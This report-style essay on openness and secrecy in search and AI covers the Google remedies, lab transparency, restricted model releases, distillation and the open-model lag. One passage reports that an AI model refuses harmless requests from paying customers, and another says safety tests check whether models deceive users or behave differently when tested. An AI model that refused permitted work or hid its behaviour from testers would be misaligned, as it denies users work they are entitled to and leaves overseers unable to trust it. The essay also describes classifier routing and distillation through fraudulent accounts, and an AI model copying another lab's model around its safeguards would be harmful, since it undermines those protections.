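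About half of American searches went through defaults that Google had paid for. On Edge, the Microsoft browser that comes with Windows, Bing was the default and handled about 80 percent of searches, though Edge users are not typical, since people who prefer Google can switch to Chrome. When Firefox made Yahoo its default in 2014, many users changed back to Google, and Firefox returned to Google in 2017. Defaults therefore strongly affect which search engine people use, but so does quality. Google's own research suggested that it could make its results noticeably worse without losing revenue, which is hard to explain if users could easily leave.

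Neeva is a useful test because its co-founder, Sridhar Ramaswamy, had run Google's advertising business. The company had experienced staff and funding, and built part of its own index. It closed its search engine in 2023, four years after it was founded. Charging for its best version limited its audience, but Neeva also struggled to persuade people to change their default search engine.

### The search case

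The August 2024 ruling held that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads shown with search results. The court did not accept Google's argument for a broader market that included specialized sites such as Expedia and Yelp. The Congressional Research Service's *District Court Holds That Google Unlawfully Monopolizes Online Search* lists the barriers to entry the court identified: high capital costs, Google's control of distribution, its brand and its scale. In the September remedies opinion, Mehta (2025) found that the default deals had kept rivals from gathering the queries and data they needed to compete and had discouraged investment and entry.

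The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) requires Google to give "qualified competitors" things they could not get by reading papers.

| What rivals can get | Terms | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data about each page in Google's index, including its address, a spam score, and when Google first saw it and last visited it | At marginal cost | Rivals may not pass it on |
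| Data on users' searches and clicks behind two of Google's ranking systems | At marginal cost, at least twice | Algorithms and ranking signals stay secret |
| Google's search results | Five-year license | No more than 40 percent of a rival's US searches in the first year, then falling |
| Google's search text ads | Five-year license | Use only in the rival's own service |

The cap on search results is meant to push rivals to build their own engines. The order also limits default deals to one year and bars Google from requiring app store licensees to carry its search app or browser.

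Google may still pay to be the default search engine. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*, the court feared that a full ban on payments would hurt small browser makers that depend on them and could raise phone prices. The court also refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. Vaheesan reports that in a separate case over tools for buying and selling online ads, another judge declined in September 2026 to break up that part of Google's business.

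The limits on contracts took effect on February 3, 2026, but data sharing is taking much longer. A committee of technical experts must help set rules for security, privacy and the selection of rivals, and its first three members did not begin full work until March 30. In *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026), the U.S. Department of Justice expected rivals to get access in late fall 2026 or early winter 2027 at the earliest. According to the department's *Joint Status Report* (2026), in August the two sides were still working out legal protection for the committee's staff and which companies those staff could join afterward. Google has complained that the enforcers want more than the court ordered, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. The Knight-Georgetown Institute warned that Google has reasons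 to comply in ways that are technically correct but not very useful, and said the data must be fresh and detailed to help rivals.

Both sides have appealed. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes Google's argument that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws." Google also says sharing data would expose its proprietary information and users' private searches. The enforcers want the appeals court to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes the states' argument that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct." Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as soon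 as December 9.

European regulators are also making Google share search data. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* that rival search engines and AI chatbots will get daily records for five years at prices based on cost. Google had tried to remove more than 90 percent of the distinct queries from the data. That would have removed much of the benefit if rare searches are where rivals lack the most information.

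### What stayed open

The best defense of open protocols is that they kept the network itself open to newcomers. Google did not need permission from AOL or Microsoft to start a search engine, and OpenAI did not need Google's to put ChatGPT on a website in 2022. Five of the 11 competitors named in the August status report are AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity. The most serious challenge to Google's search engine may therefore come from firms that used the open web to offer something different.

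Open protocols did much less to keep internet access competitive. In the late 1990s thousands of American companies sold dial-up service, because customers could reach any of them over an ordinary telephone line. Broadband depended on lines that cable and telephone companies owned, and in 2002 and 2005 regulators decided not to make them share those lines with rival internet providers. Many homes ended up with only one or two fast services, even though the internet's protocols had not changed.

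Brookings argues that the major platforms championed openness while they were small, used it to grow, and then denied it to the companies that came after them. The history of their interfaces largely supports this. Twitter let outside programmers build on its service but restricted them from 2012. Facebook opened its platform in 2007 and later withdrew much of the access. Google's chat service could exchange messages with other companies' services through an open protocol until Google began to phase that out in 2013.

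A company has less reason to support open protocols as it grows. Suppose one messaging service has 1 million users and another has 99 million. Connecting them lets each user of the small service reach 99 million more people, but each user of the large one gains only 1 million, and the large service loses its main attraction, which is that its users can reach more people. In 1999 AOL, the leader in instant messaging, repeatedly blocked Microsoft's new service from connecting to its own. Microsoft, the newcomer in this market, called for open standards while it was defending itself in court over its treatment of Netscape.

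Research fits the ladder story less well. Brin and Page complained in 1998 that commercial secrecy had left search technology "largely a black art", but Stanford had already applied for their patent, and Google later kept its ranking formula secret. Google still published much other research after it became dominant, including the 2017 paper on the Transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Like AT&T with the transistor, Google could share research without endangering its profits, because they depended on users, data and distribution that its papers did not give away.

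## What AI labs published and what they now withhold

"Attention Is All You Need," Google's June 2017 paper introducing the Transformer, gave outsiders most of what they needed to build one. It described the design, the training data and the training settings, and Google also released code. The largest model trained in three and a half days on eight graphics chips, which a university laboratory could afford. Google received a patent on the design in 2019 but has apparently never sued anyone for using it.

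AI developers have since withdrawn these kinds of openness one at a time. Most stopped releasing their best models before they stopped describing them.

### From the Transformer to Muse

At its founding in 2015, OpenAI said it would encourage its researchers to publish code and would share any patents with the world (Björkegren 2026, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*). In 2018 it released the code and weights of its first GPT language model, which was based on the Transformer.

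In February 2019 OpenAI described GPT-2 but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model for influence campaigns. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students at Brown University had followed the published method and released their own version, using about $50,000 worth of computing. Withholding the model gave little protection while others could repeat the published method at that cost.

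OpenAI withheld the weights of GPT-3 in 2020 and sold access to the model over the internet. The GPT-3 paper still disclosed the model's size (175 billion parameters) and the mix of text used to train it. The GPT-4 report of March 2023 was about a hundred pages long but left out the model's size and architecture, the hardware, the amount of computing, the data and the training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

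Meta, by contrast, released its model weights for a time. On February 24, 2023, it announced Llama and offered the weights to researchers whose applications it approved. Someone leaked them a week later, and on July 18 Meta let anyone download Llama 2. The license required companies with more than 700 million monthly users, in practice a few of Meta's largest rivals, to get Meta's permission. It also barred people from using Llama's outputs to improve other language models.

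Google kept publishing for longer. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing current and former researchers, reported that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, was delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months and requiring researchers to convince several colleagues before publishing. The lab still published hundreds of papers a year, so the limits mainly affected the work most useful to competitors.

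In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the company would need to be careful about what it open sourced. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model in the line that replaced Llama as its flagship. People could use it in Meta's apps but not download it, though Meta said it hoped to open later versions. OpenAI had moved slightly the other way in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, but these were weaker than the models it sold.

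### What leading labs disclose now

The best comparison of what labs disclose is a yearly index that scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses how much computing it used. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), 13 companies averaged 41, down from an average of 58 in 2024.

That drop probably overstates the change. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, several became stricter, and some of the companies that joined the index in 2025 scored very low. But seven of the nine companies scored in both years did worse, and the largest falls were at Mistral (37 points) and Meta (29), which had become known for their open models. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell from 74 percent to 30 percent, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

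The table gives the share of indicators that five companies satisfied for their main models as of May 2025.

| Information about | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | DeepSeek | Alibaba | Average of all 13 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How the company got its training data | 25% | 8% | 33% | 17% | 17% | 31% |
| Size and makeup of the data | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 20% | 15% |
| Computing used | 0% | 0% | 11% | 44% | 11% | 26% |
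| The model's size and design | 25% | 0% | 0% | 75% | 75% | 38% |
| Risks | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 32% |
| Safeguards built into the model | 80% | 80% | 40% | 20% | 0% | 37% |

The index measures accountability to the public, and much of what raises a company's score, such as a clear policy on misuse, is of little help to a competitor. Anthropic scored 46 overall and DeepSeek 32, but a rival would learn far more about building a model from DeepSeek.

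Anthropic followed the same pattern in 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company's strongest models that June, is more than 300 pages long and describes the training data as a proprietary mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and data generated by other models. According to *Behold Mythos!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic did not disclose the parameter count, architecture, training data or training methods.

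The EU's AI Act now requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, but the summary can be very general. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) reported that its crawlers collected web pages from March 2024 to July 2026 and may have encountered "most forms of publicly available online data".

Companies say even less about computing and cost. In the index, only IBM and the business-software company Writer disclosed how much computing they used or what their models cost. IBM said its Granite model cost $10 million, including $4 million for processing data and $2 million for the main training run. The models that probably used the most computing came from the companies that disclosed least about it. Only IBM released code that others could use to train its model.

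Labs began hiding reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working through a problem, once the traces became valuable. When OpenAI launched its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of the trace and gave "competitive advantage" as one reason. By mid-2025, Anthropic and Google were also showing summaries.

Five of the 13 companies in the index released the weights of their main models, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not.

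Safety tests are the main exception to the secrecy. Most of the June system card covers tests of whether the model helps with weapons or cyberattacks, deceives its users, or behaves differently when it notices it is being tested. But outsiders usually can't repeat such tests. Of the companies in the 2025 index, only IBM published what others would need to rerun its risk evaluations, and none disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions.

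### The Chinese technical reports

The leading Chinese developers published much more about how they built their models. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on its V3 model gives the size (671 billion parameters, of which the model uses 37 billion at a time), the amount of training text (14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of words) and the hardware (2,048 Nvidia H800 chips). It also estimates that the final training run cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments. A month later, DeepSeek explained how it had trained V3 to reason and released the resulting model, R1, under a license that let others train on its outputs.

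Moonshot's July 2025 report on Kimi K2 describes a trillion-parameter model and the training method that kept such a large run stable. Under the license, products with more than 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name. Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and let anyone use the weights, but kept its largest Qwen models, the Max series, closed.

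In these cases publication, permission and release came together, as they did with TCP/IP and Berkeley's code, but the training data was not included. DeepSeek and Alibaba each met only 17 percent of the indicators on where their data came from, a lower share than Anthropic or Google. A rival can therefore copy the design and run the model but must gather its own training text. The companies also published little about safety, so a lab can help its rivals while telling the public little about the dangers of its products.

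### Models that outsiders can't fully use

Until April 2026, a customer could usually buy access to a leading lab's best model, even if the lab explained nothing about it. That month, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too capable at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release, and gave access only to a small group of companies and organizations that defend important software.

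Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the launch announcement from June 9, explains how the company released one model, with the same weights, as two products. Mythos 5 went to approved partners with some of its safeguards lifted. Anyone could buy Fable 5, but separate AI systems called classifiers checked its requests. If a request appeared to involve cyberattacks, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, an older model answered it and the user got a notice. Anthropic said this affected fewer than 5 percent of sessions, but it affected biologists much more, because most requests in their field went to the older model.

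Three days after the launch, the US government used its export-control powers to order a suspension of access to both models. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that investors and executives wanted clear rules instead of case-by-case decisions about who could use the strongest models. Sales later resumed, and Anthropic has gradually let more people use the less restricted version. By November, organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for access, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

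OpenAI made a similar choice. It slowed the release of its Astra model in August because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI then planned to release Astra broadly but at first reserve its strongest cyber abilities for trusted testers. A security start-up without approval may therefore have to compete with approved firms that have a better tool, even if both can pay for it.

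AI companies never release some of their models. In August Anthropic disclosed an unreleased system called Model 2, which its staff used heavily for coding and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release. So a developer may withhold a model for reasons other than danger.

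In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones. The report relies on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some people at the companies wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

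If the labs do keep their best models to themselves, outsiders might reach them only through finished products for business, science or mathematics, an arrangement that Mills says some people favor. A start-up that now builds its product on a lab's model could then face a competing product from the lab, based on a better model. Rivals also couldn't study or distill the withheld models, because they couldn't query them.

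### Which reasons mattered

Labs usually give several reasons for secrecy at once, and those reasons mostly support the same decisions. A company will keep its weights secret whether it wants to protect its profits or fears misuse. The two motives are easier to tell apart when they conflict or when only one explains a decision.

The evidence that labs withhold information for commercial advantage is strongest for technical details. When GPT-4 came out, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said competition was at that point a more important reason than safety for leaving such details out of the report. The timing is also consistent with a commercial motive. Björkegren notes that some observers linked the shift to secrecy to the arrival of models that could make money, whereas OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 came when it had no product to protect. Wan and colleagues write that companies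 may see their computing infrastructure as a competitive edge, and that copyright lawsuits discourage them from describing their data. Anthropic settled one such lawsuit for $1.5 billion.

IBM faced the same copyright law, yet it met every indicator on data, computing and methods. Wan and colleagues see the wide differences between companies as a sign that transparency is largely a choice. But IBM's model cost only $10 million and was far from the frontier, so IBM had fewer valuable secrets to protect.

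Concern about misuse better explains the limits on access, because these cost the labs sales. Anthropic could have sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April, and it still refuses harmless requests from paying customers. OpenAI delayed Astra while preparing to sell shares to the public. Some of this caution may also be good business, since a serious cyberattack using a lab's model would hurt the lab. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that Anthropic released a public version less than three months after calling existing safeguards insufficient. The company says its safeguards had improved, which is plausible, but it also had a strong incentive to find them good enough. Limited computing power also affected access, and Anthropic said it would offer Fable 5 to subscribers in stages as capacity allowed.

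The fear of speeding up rivals is the hardest reason to assess. The June system card describes a fourth kind of classifier, which the launch announcement did not mention. It blocks help with frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train a large model or designing AI chips. Anthropic says it is concerned that other developers would build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards, though it is uncertain how severe this risk is. Two days after the launch, Anthropic changed this classifier so that an older model answers the blocked requests. In November it gave a similar reason for redacting much of an assessment of its research pace by METR, an evaluation group. Anthropic's terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models. Safety and commercial arguments both lead to the same rule, so the decision doesn't show which one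 persuaded the company.

Labs have both safety and commercial reasons to prevent distillation, which trains one model on another's answers. Anthropic says it has found large-scale attempts in authoritarian countries to copy Claude's abilities, and that the copies could reach the public without safeguards. The copies would also compete with Claude. Because distillation relies on a model's answers, labs that have already stopped publishing their methods still have a reason to limit ordinary use of their products and hide their models' reasoning.

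### Who paid for the open years

The open period did help a newcomer take the lead. OpenAI used the Transformer, a design Google had published, and when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Google had no comparable public product. "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the Transformer, had eight authors, all of whom had left Google by the end of 2023. Several started AI companies, including Cohere and Character.AI, so know-how spread with them much as it had from Bell and Fairchild.

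It is harder to say that the market was competitive, because before 2020 almost nobody sold access to large language models. Companies competed mainly for researchers, who wanted to publish. The money for research came from other businesses, much as AT&T's telephone monopoly had paid for research at Bell Labs. Google's parent company took in about $111 billion in 2017, most of it from advertising, and Google already dominated search. Facebook used its social-media profits to develop PyTorch, a free programming tool that became standard in AI research, and later, as Meta, to develop Llama. OpenAI started as a nonprofit but took $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019.

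Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, calls the later stage of AI openness "strategic market openness", in which heavily funded companies give models away to compete for technological leadership. Foster cites Meta's reported AI capital spending of $60 billion to $65 billion. In this account, openness doesn't remove the leading firms' power, but their rivalry may still let other companies learn and catch up. Foster also expected openness to remain important, and perhaps grow, because it serves commercial ends.

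The Chinese labs' behavior has fit that forecast so far, but Meta's has weakened it. A company that gives its models away to improve its position can stop when it sees a better strategy. Meta's revenue still comes almost entirely from advertising, so it lost little by closing its best models. American start-ups that had built on Llama can keep using the versions they have, but those that want a newer open model often have to choose a Chinese one.

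## How rivals catch up with closed AI labs

Secrecy has not given the leading AI labs a long head start. On December 3, 2026, the best publicly downloadable model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, did as well on a broad set of tests as Anthropic's strongest public model had three months earlier. Anthropic had published little about how it built that model, so Moonshot must have learned most of what it needed in other ways.

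### How knowledge gets out

When a lab releases a product, its rivals learn that it can be done. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks AI progress, compares this to the four-minute mile, because after one lab succeeds, others realize that they can too and try to work out how. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 is an early example. In late 2020 it predicted the shapes of proteins far more accurately than any earlier system, but DeepMind didn't publish the details until July 2021. By then a small university team had come close to matching it, with little more than a conference talk to go on.

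Staff also take what they know to new employers. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021, and its Claude models now lead several rankings. Anthropic is the best AI example of an outsider taking the lead after labs began to close off their research. Like Intel, it started with a lot of investors' money and people who had learned the work at an older company. But hiring can also favor the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that a junior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic earns around $350,000 a year, about twice what DeepSeek pays after adjusting for living costs.

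Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can examine its design, adapt the model and see how it behaves. Moonshot, for example, gave Kimi K2 a design close to that of DeepSeek's V3. But none of the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with a full account of its training data. The leading labs rarely release the weights of their best models, so open weights mostly spread what followers have already worked out.

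Distillation draws more directly on a closed model, and in effect it makes the leader pay for part of the follower's training.

The leading labs also benefit from some of this exchange, since they read the open labs' papers and hire their researchers. Even a rival that learned a secret on the day a model was released would need perhaps three months to train a new one. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copying ideas can make up for having a tenth of the computing power, but estimates that distillation could close a good part of the gap.

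### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. OpenAI said it had trained them with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results instead of giving it examples to copy. It said results improved with more of this training and more time to think. It reported that o1 solved 74 percent of the problems on AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, while its earlier model GPT-4o solved 12 percent.

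OpenAI did not explain how it rewarded the models, which problems it used or how much computing it needed, and it hid the models' reasoning. But rivals now knew which direction to take and roughly how much they stood to gain.

DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model ten weeks later. On January 20, 2025, it released the finished model, R1, and published the method. The researchers started from V3, the general model they had described in December. They gave it problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming tasks, and had it attempt each one several times. A program scored the attempts, and the training made the model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored above the average for the same problem.

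The researchers gave this first version no examples of how to reason, yet its reasoning grew longer and it began to go back and correct its mistakes. But the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. To make R1, the researchers therefore trained the model on a small set of readable solutions before the reinforcement learning, and trained it further on a wider range of questions afterward. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved, as reported by DeepSeek.

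| Test | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek R1 | OpenAI o1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics exam) | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 90.2 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |

DeepSeek's R1 tied OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and trailed it in science. It came out 130 days after o1-preview and only a few weeks after the full version of o1, which was released in December 2024. Catching up on a wider mix of tests probably took longer. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, o1 scores 142.7 and an improved R1 from May 2025 scores 142.2.

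OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distilling its models. In the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers said they had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's answers, although the web pages they had collected for V3 contained many of them. OpenAI had hidden o1's reasoning, so DeepSeek could hardly have copied it directly. R1's reasoning ability probably came mostly from the published method.

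R1's cost is also disputed. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, put its training at under $6 million and compared this with the $5 billion to $10 billion that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had forecast for leading models in 2025 and 2026. Most of the under-$6 million figure is the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3's final training run, which is 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Teaching the model to reason added about $294,000 in computing costs, according to figures in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*.

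These sums leave out salaries, earlier research, failed experiments and the price of buying chips. SemiAnalysis estimated at the time that DeepSeek and the hedge fund behind it had spent well over $500 million on hardware, so a new company with $6 million could not have built R1. DeepSeek was still efficient compared with other companies' final runs, which is the fair comparison. Stanford's AI Index estimated the computing cost of GPT-4 at $79 million and of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at $170 million, about 13 and 29 times DeepSeek's total. Epoch AI guesses that o1 took ten times as much computing as R1, but calls this speculative.

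### How long the lag is

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, measures how many days each open-weight model trails the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score on a combined index. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 when Moonshot released its weights on November 4, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score. Nobody released a better open model in the next 29 days, so by December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

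The lag between open and closed models grows every day until somebody releases a better open model, so it is shortest when measured on release day. Epoch AI instead compared the best open-weight model with the best closed model on every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. The average lag was four months, up from three in an earlier study that covered January 2023 to October 2025. Epoch AI counted an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed one was better by a statistically significant margin. When it required the open model to have the higher score, the lag was six months.

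The lag also varies by field. Epoch AI's cybersecurity index combines about fifteen tests, most of which measure whether a model can turn a known weakness into a working attack. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had the best score of any open-weight model in October, at 160. That put it between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April), so it was six to seven months behind. The best closed models scored 171. Some of the scores come from only a few tests.

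The table adds Mozilla's estimate, based on the length of the tasks models can finish, and one from *How far behind are open models?*, which compares models on 17 benchmarks. It also includes figures from two government testers, the UK's AI Security Institute (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*) and its American counterpart, CAISI.

| Source | What it measured | Lag in months |
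| --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka | General ability, best open-weight model | 3 |
| Raschka | General ability, best American open-weight model | 6 |
| Epoch AI | General ability | 4 (6 by the stricter rule) |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 |
| CAISI | General ability of GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| CAISI | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 |
| Mantell and Stewart | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
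| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 |

The last two rows suggest that many of the others are too low. Developers can tune a model to do well on tests that anyone can download, but not on tests they have never seen. Epoch AI also warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly for this reason.

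Unreleased models bias the estimates in the same direction. If a lab finishes a model in January and releases it in May, and an open-weight model matches it in August, the measured lag is three months, but the follower is seven months behind the lab. Raschka and Epoch AI both mention this problem. It matters more now that Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly have models far stronger than their public ones. If the leaders slow their releases, open models will seem to catch up faster even if they aren't improving any faster. Open-weight developers sometimes delay releases too, which offsets a little of the bias. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights while it finished safety work.

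### The dispute over distillation

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting about 16 million exchanges with Claude through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed about 3.4 million of them to Moonshot and said these focused on coding, using software tools and long multi-step tasks. Moonshot later reported that its Kimi K3 model had its strongest results in the same areas. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied training the model on such data.

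On September 8, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials had defended distillation in July talks as a standard technique. Developers often use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models. It isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict it.

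An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told the agency it was one factor among several.

The technical evidence fits the second view better. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models on R1's answers. The 32-billion-parameter version solved 72.6 percent of the AIME math problems, close to R1's 79.8 percent, but only 62.1 percent of the GPQA science questions, against R1's 71.5 percent. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 28.9 percent of the AIME problems. Distillation can therefore be a cheap way to make a model good at one kind of task, but it is less effective at making a model good at many kinds, and a much smaller model performs far worse than the original.

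Copying also works poorly for long tasks, because a copied model was trained on the teacher's successful steps but not on recovering from its own mistakes. If it has a 1 percent chance of going wrong at each step, the chance that it goes wrong somewhere is 18 percent in a task of 20 steps and 87 percent in one of 200. A developer that wants a model to work unattended for hours still needs its own reinforcement learning, and has less to copy when labs hide their models' reasoning.

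The three-month difference between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo doesn't settle the question, because it could have more than one cause. Chinese developers may distill more freely than American ones, but the strongest American labs also sell access to their best models instead of releasing the weights, so the American models in the open-weight rankings come from weaker labs.

### Usage without revenue

On November 20 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American start-ups and large firms were adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, effective and easy to customize. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as the report's examples. The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years.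 They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

Usage can shift quickly on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers send requests to many companies' models. The closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 62 percent of its traffic in January 2026 and 23 percent in July. Their own traffic still grew almost fortyfold between January 2025 and July 2026, but total traffic grew much faster. But OpenRouter attracts people who like to switch models, and most people who use Claude don't go through it.

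Open models have gained much less revenue than usage. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026) writes that open models now do about a third of the world's AI work but collect only about 4 percent of the revenue. By those figures, closed models earn about twelve times as much for the same amount of work. Krikorian is Mozilla's chief technology officer and favors open models, so he has no obvious reason to understate their income.

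Measured by use, open models have clearly entered the market, and customers have gained from lower prices, but few of the profits have gone to the newcomers. Part of the reason is the kind of work open models do. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that they will spread mainly in repetitive automation, where a buyer wants the cheapest model that is good enough. A company that runs an open model on its own computers may also pay the developer nothing.

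### How investors reacted

Stock prices roughly show which companies investors expected to lose from open releases. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* compares the days around the releases of R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026. The S&P 500 fell 1.5 percent both times, but different companies lost the most.

| Company | Around R1 | Around Kimi K3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
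| Nvidia (AI chips) | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai, Chinese lab) | not listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax (Chinese lab) | not listed | −17.1% |

R1 apparently made investors think that AI would need fewer chips. That fear proved wrong for at least the next year, as Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in early 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Kimi K3 was priced close to the leading closed models and hurt other Chinese labs most. Those labs sold similar models and, unlike Alphabet or Alibaba, had no other large business. In Teece's terms, investors expected an open release to hurt firms without complementary assets, and those firms were mostly newcomers.

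Two events are a small sample, and other news moved prices on the same days. In July 2026, chip stocks were also falling and investors were worried about the war with Iran.

Björkegren studied more releases, 47 between late 2022 and 2025, of which 23 were open-weight. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell by about a tenth of a percentage point around the typical closed release and rose by about as much around the typical open one. The difference did not depend on how good the model was or whether it was Chinese. Investors may expect the gains from open models to reach more of the economy, but Björkegren offers several other explanations, including that the two kinds of release happened to coincide with different market movements. The result doesn't show whether open releases weaken the leading labs.

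### What followers depend on

A lag of three or six months measures how long ago the leaders were where the followers are now, not how long the followers will take to reach the leaders' current position. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* calls these the backward-looking and forward-looking gaps and notes that most published figures are backward-looking.

Mozilla estimates that the length of task models can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. Open models lag by 4.4 months, which at the closed models' pace means that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But followers may be improving faster partly because they can copy the leaders. Once they have copied everything the leaders have shown, they have to make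 their own discoveries, and their earlier speed is weak evidence of how quickly they will do that.

So far, no rival has overtaken the leading labs by following them. In Epoch AI's index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. Interconnects argues that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, leaving open models in "perpetual catch-up". Customers who want those tasks done pay the leaders' prices until the followers' models can do them too, and by then the leaders' models can usually do newer ones.

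Most of the routes also depend on choices that labs could change. If Anthropic and OpenAI kept their best models to themselves, rivals might not know what had become possible. Staff would still leave, and rivals would still make their own discoveries, but both take longer than querying a product. Followers that can't afford to train a large model also depend on other companies' openness. R1's success led Baidu, which had kept its models closed, to release the weights of ERNIE 4.5, but a developer can also stop releasing weights, as Meta did after Llama.

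## Computing power, data and customers as barriers in AI

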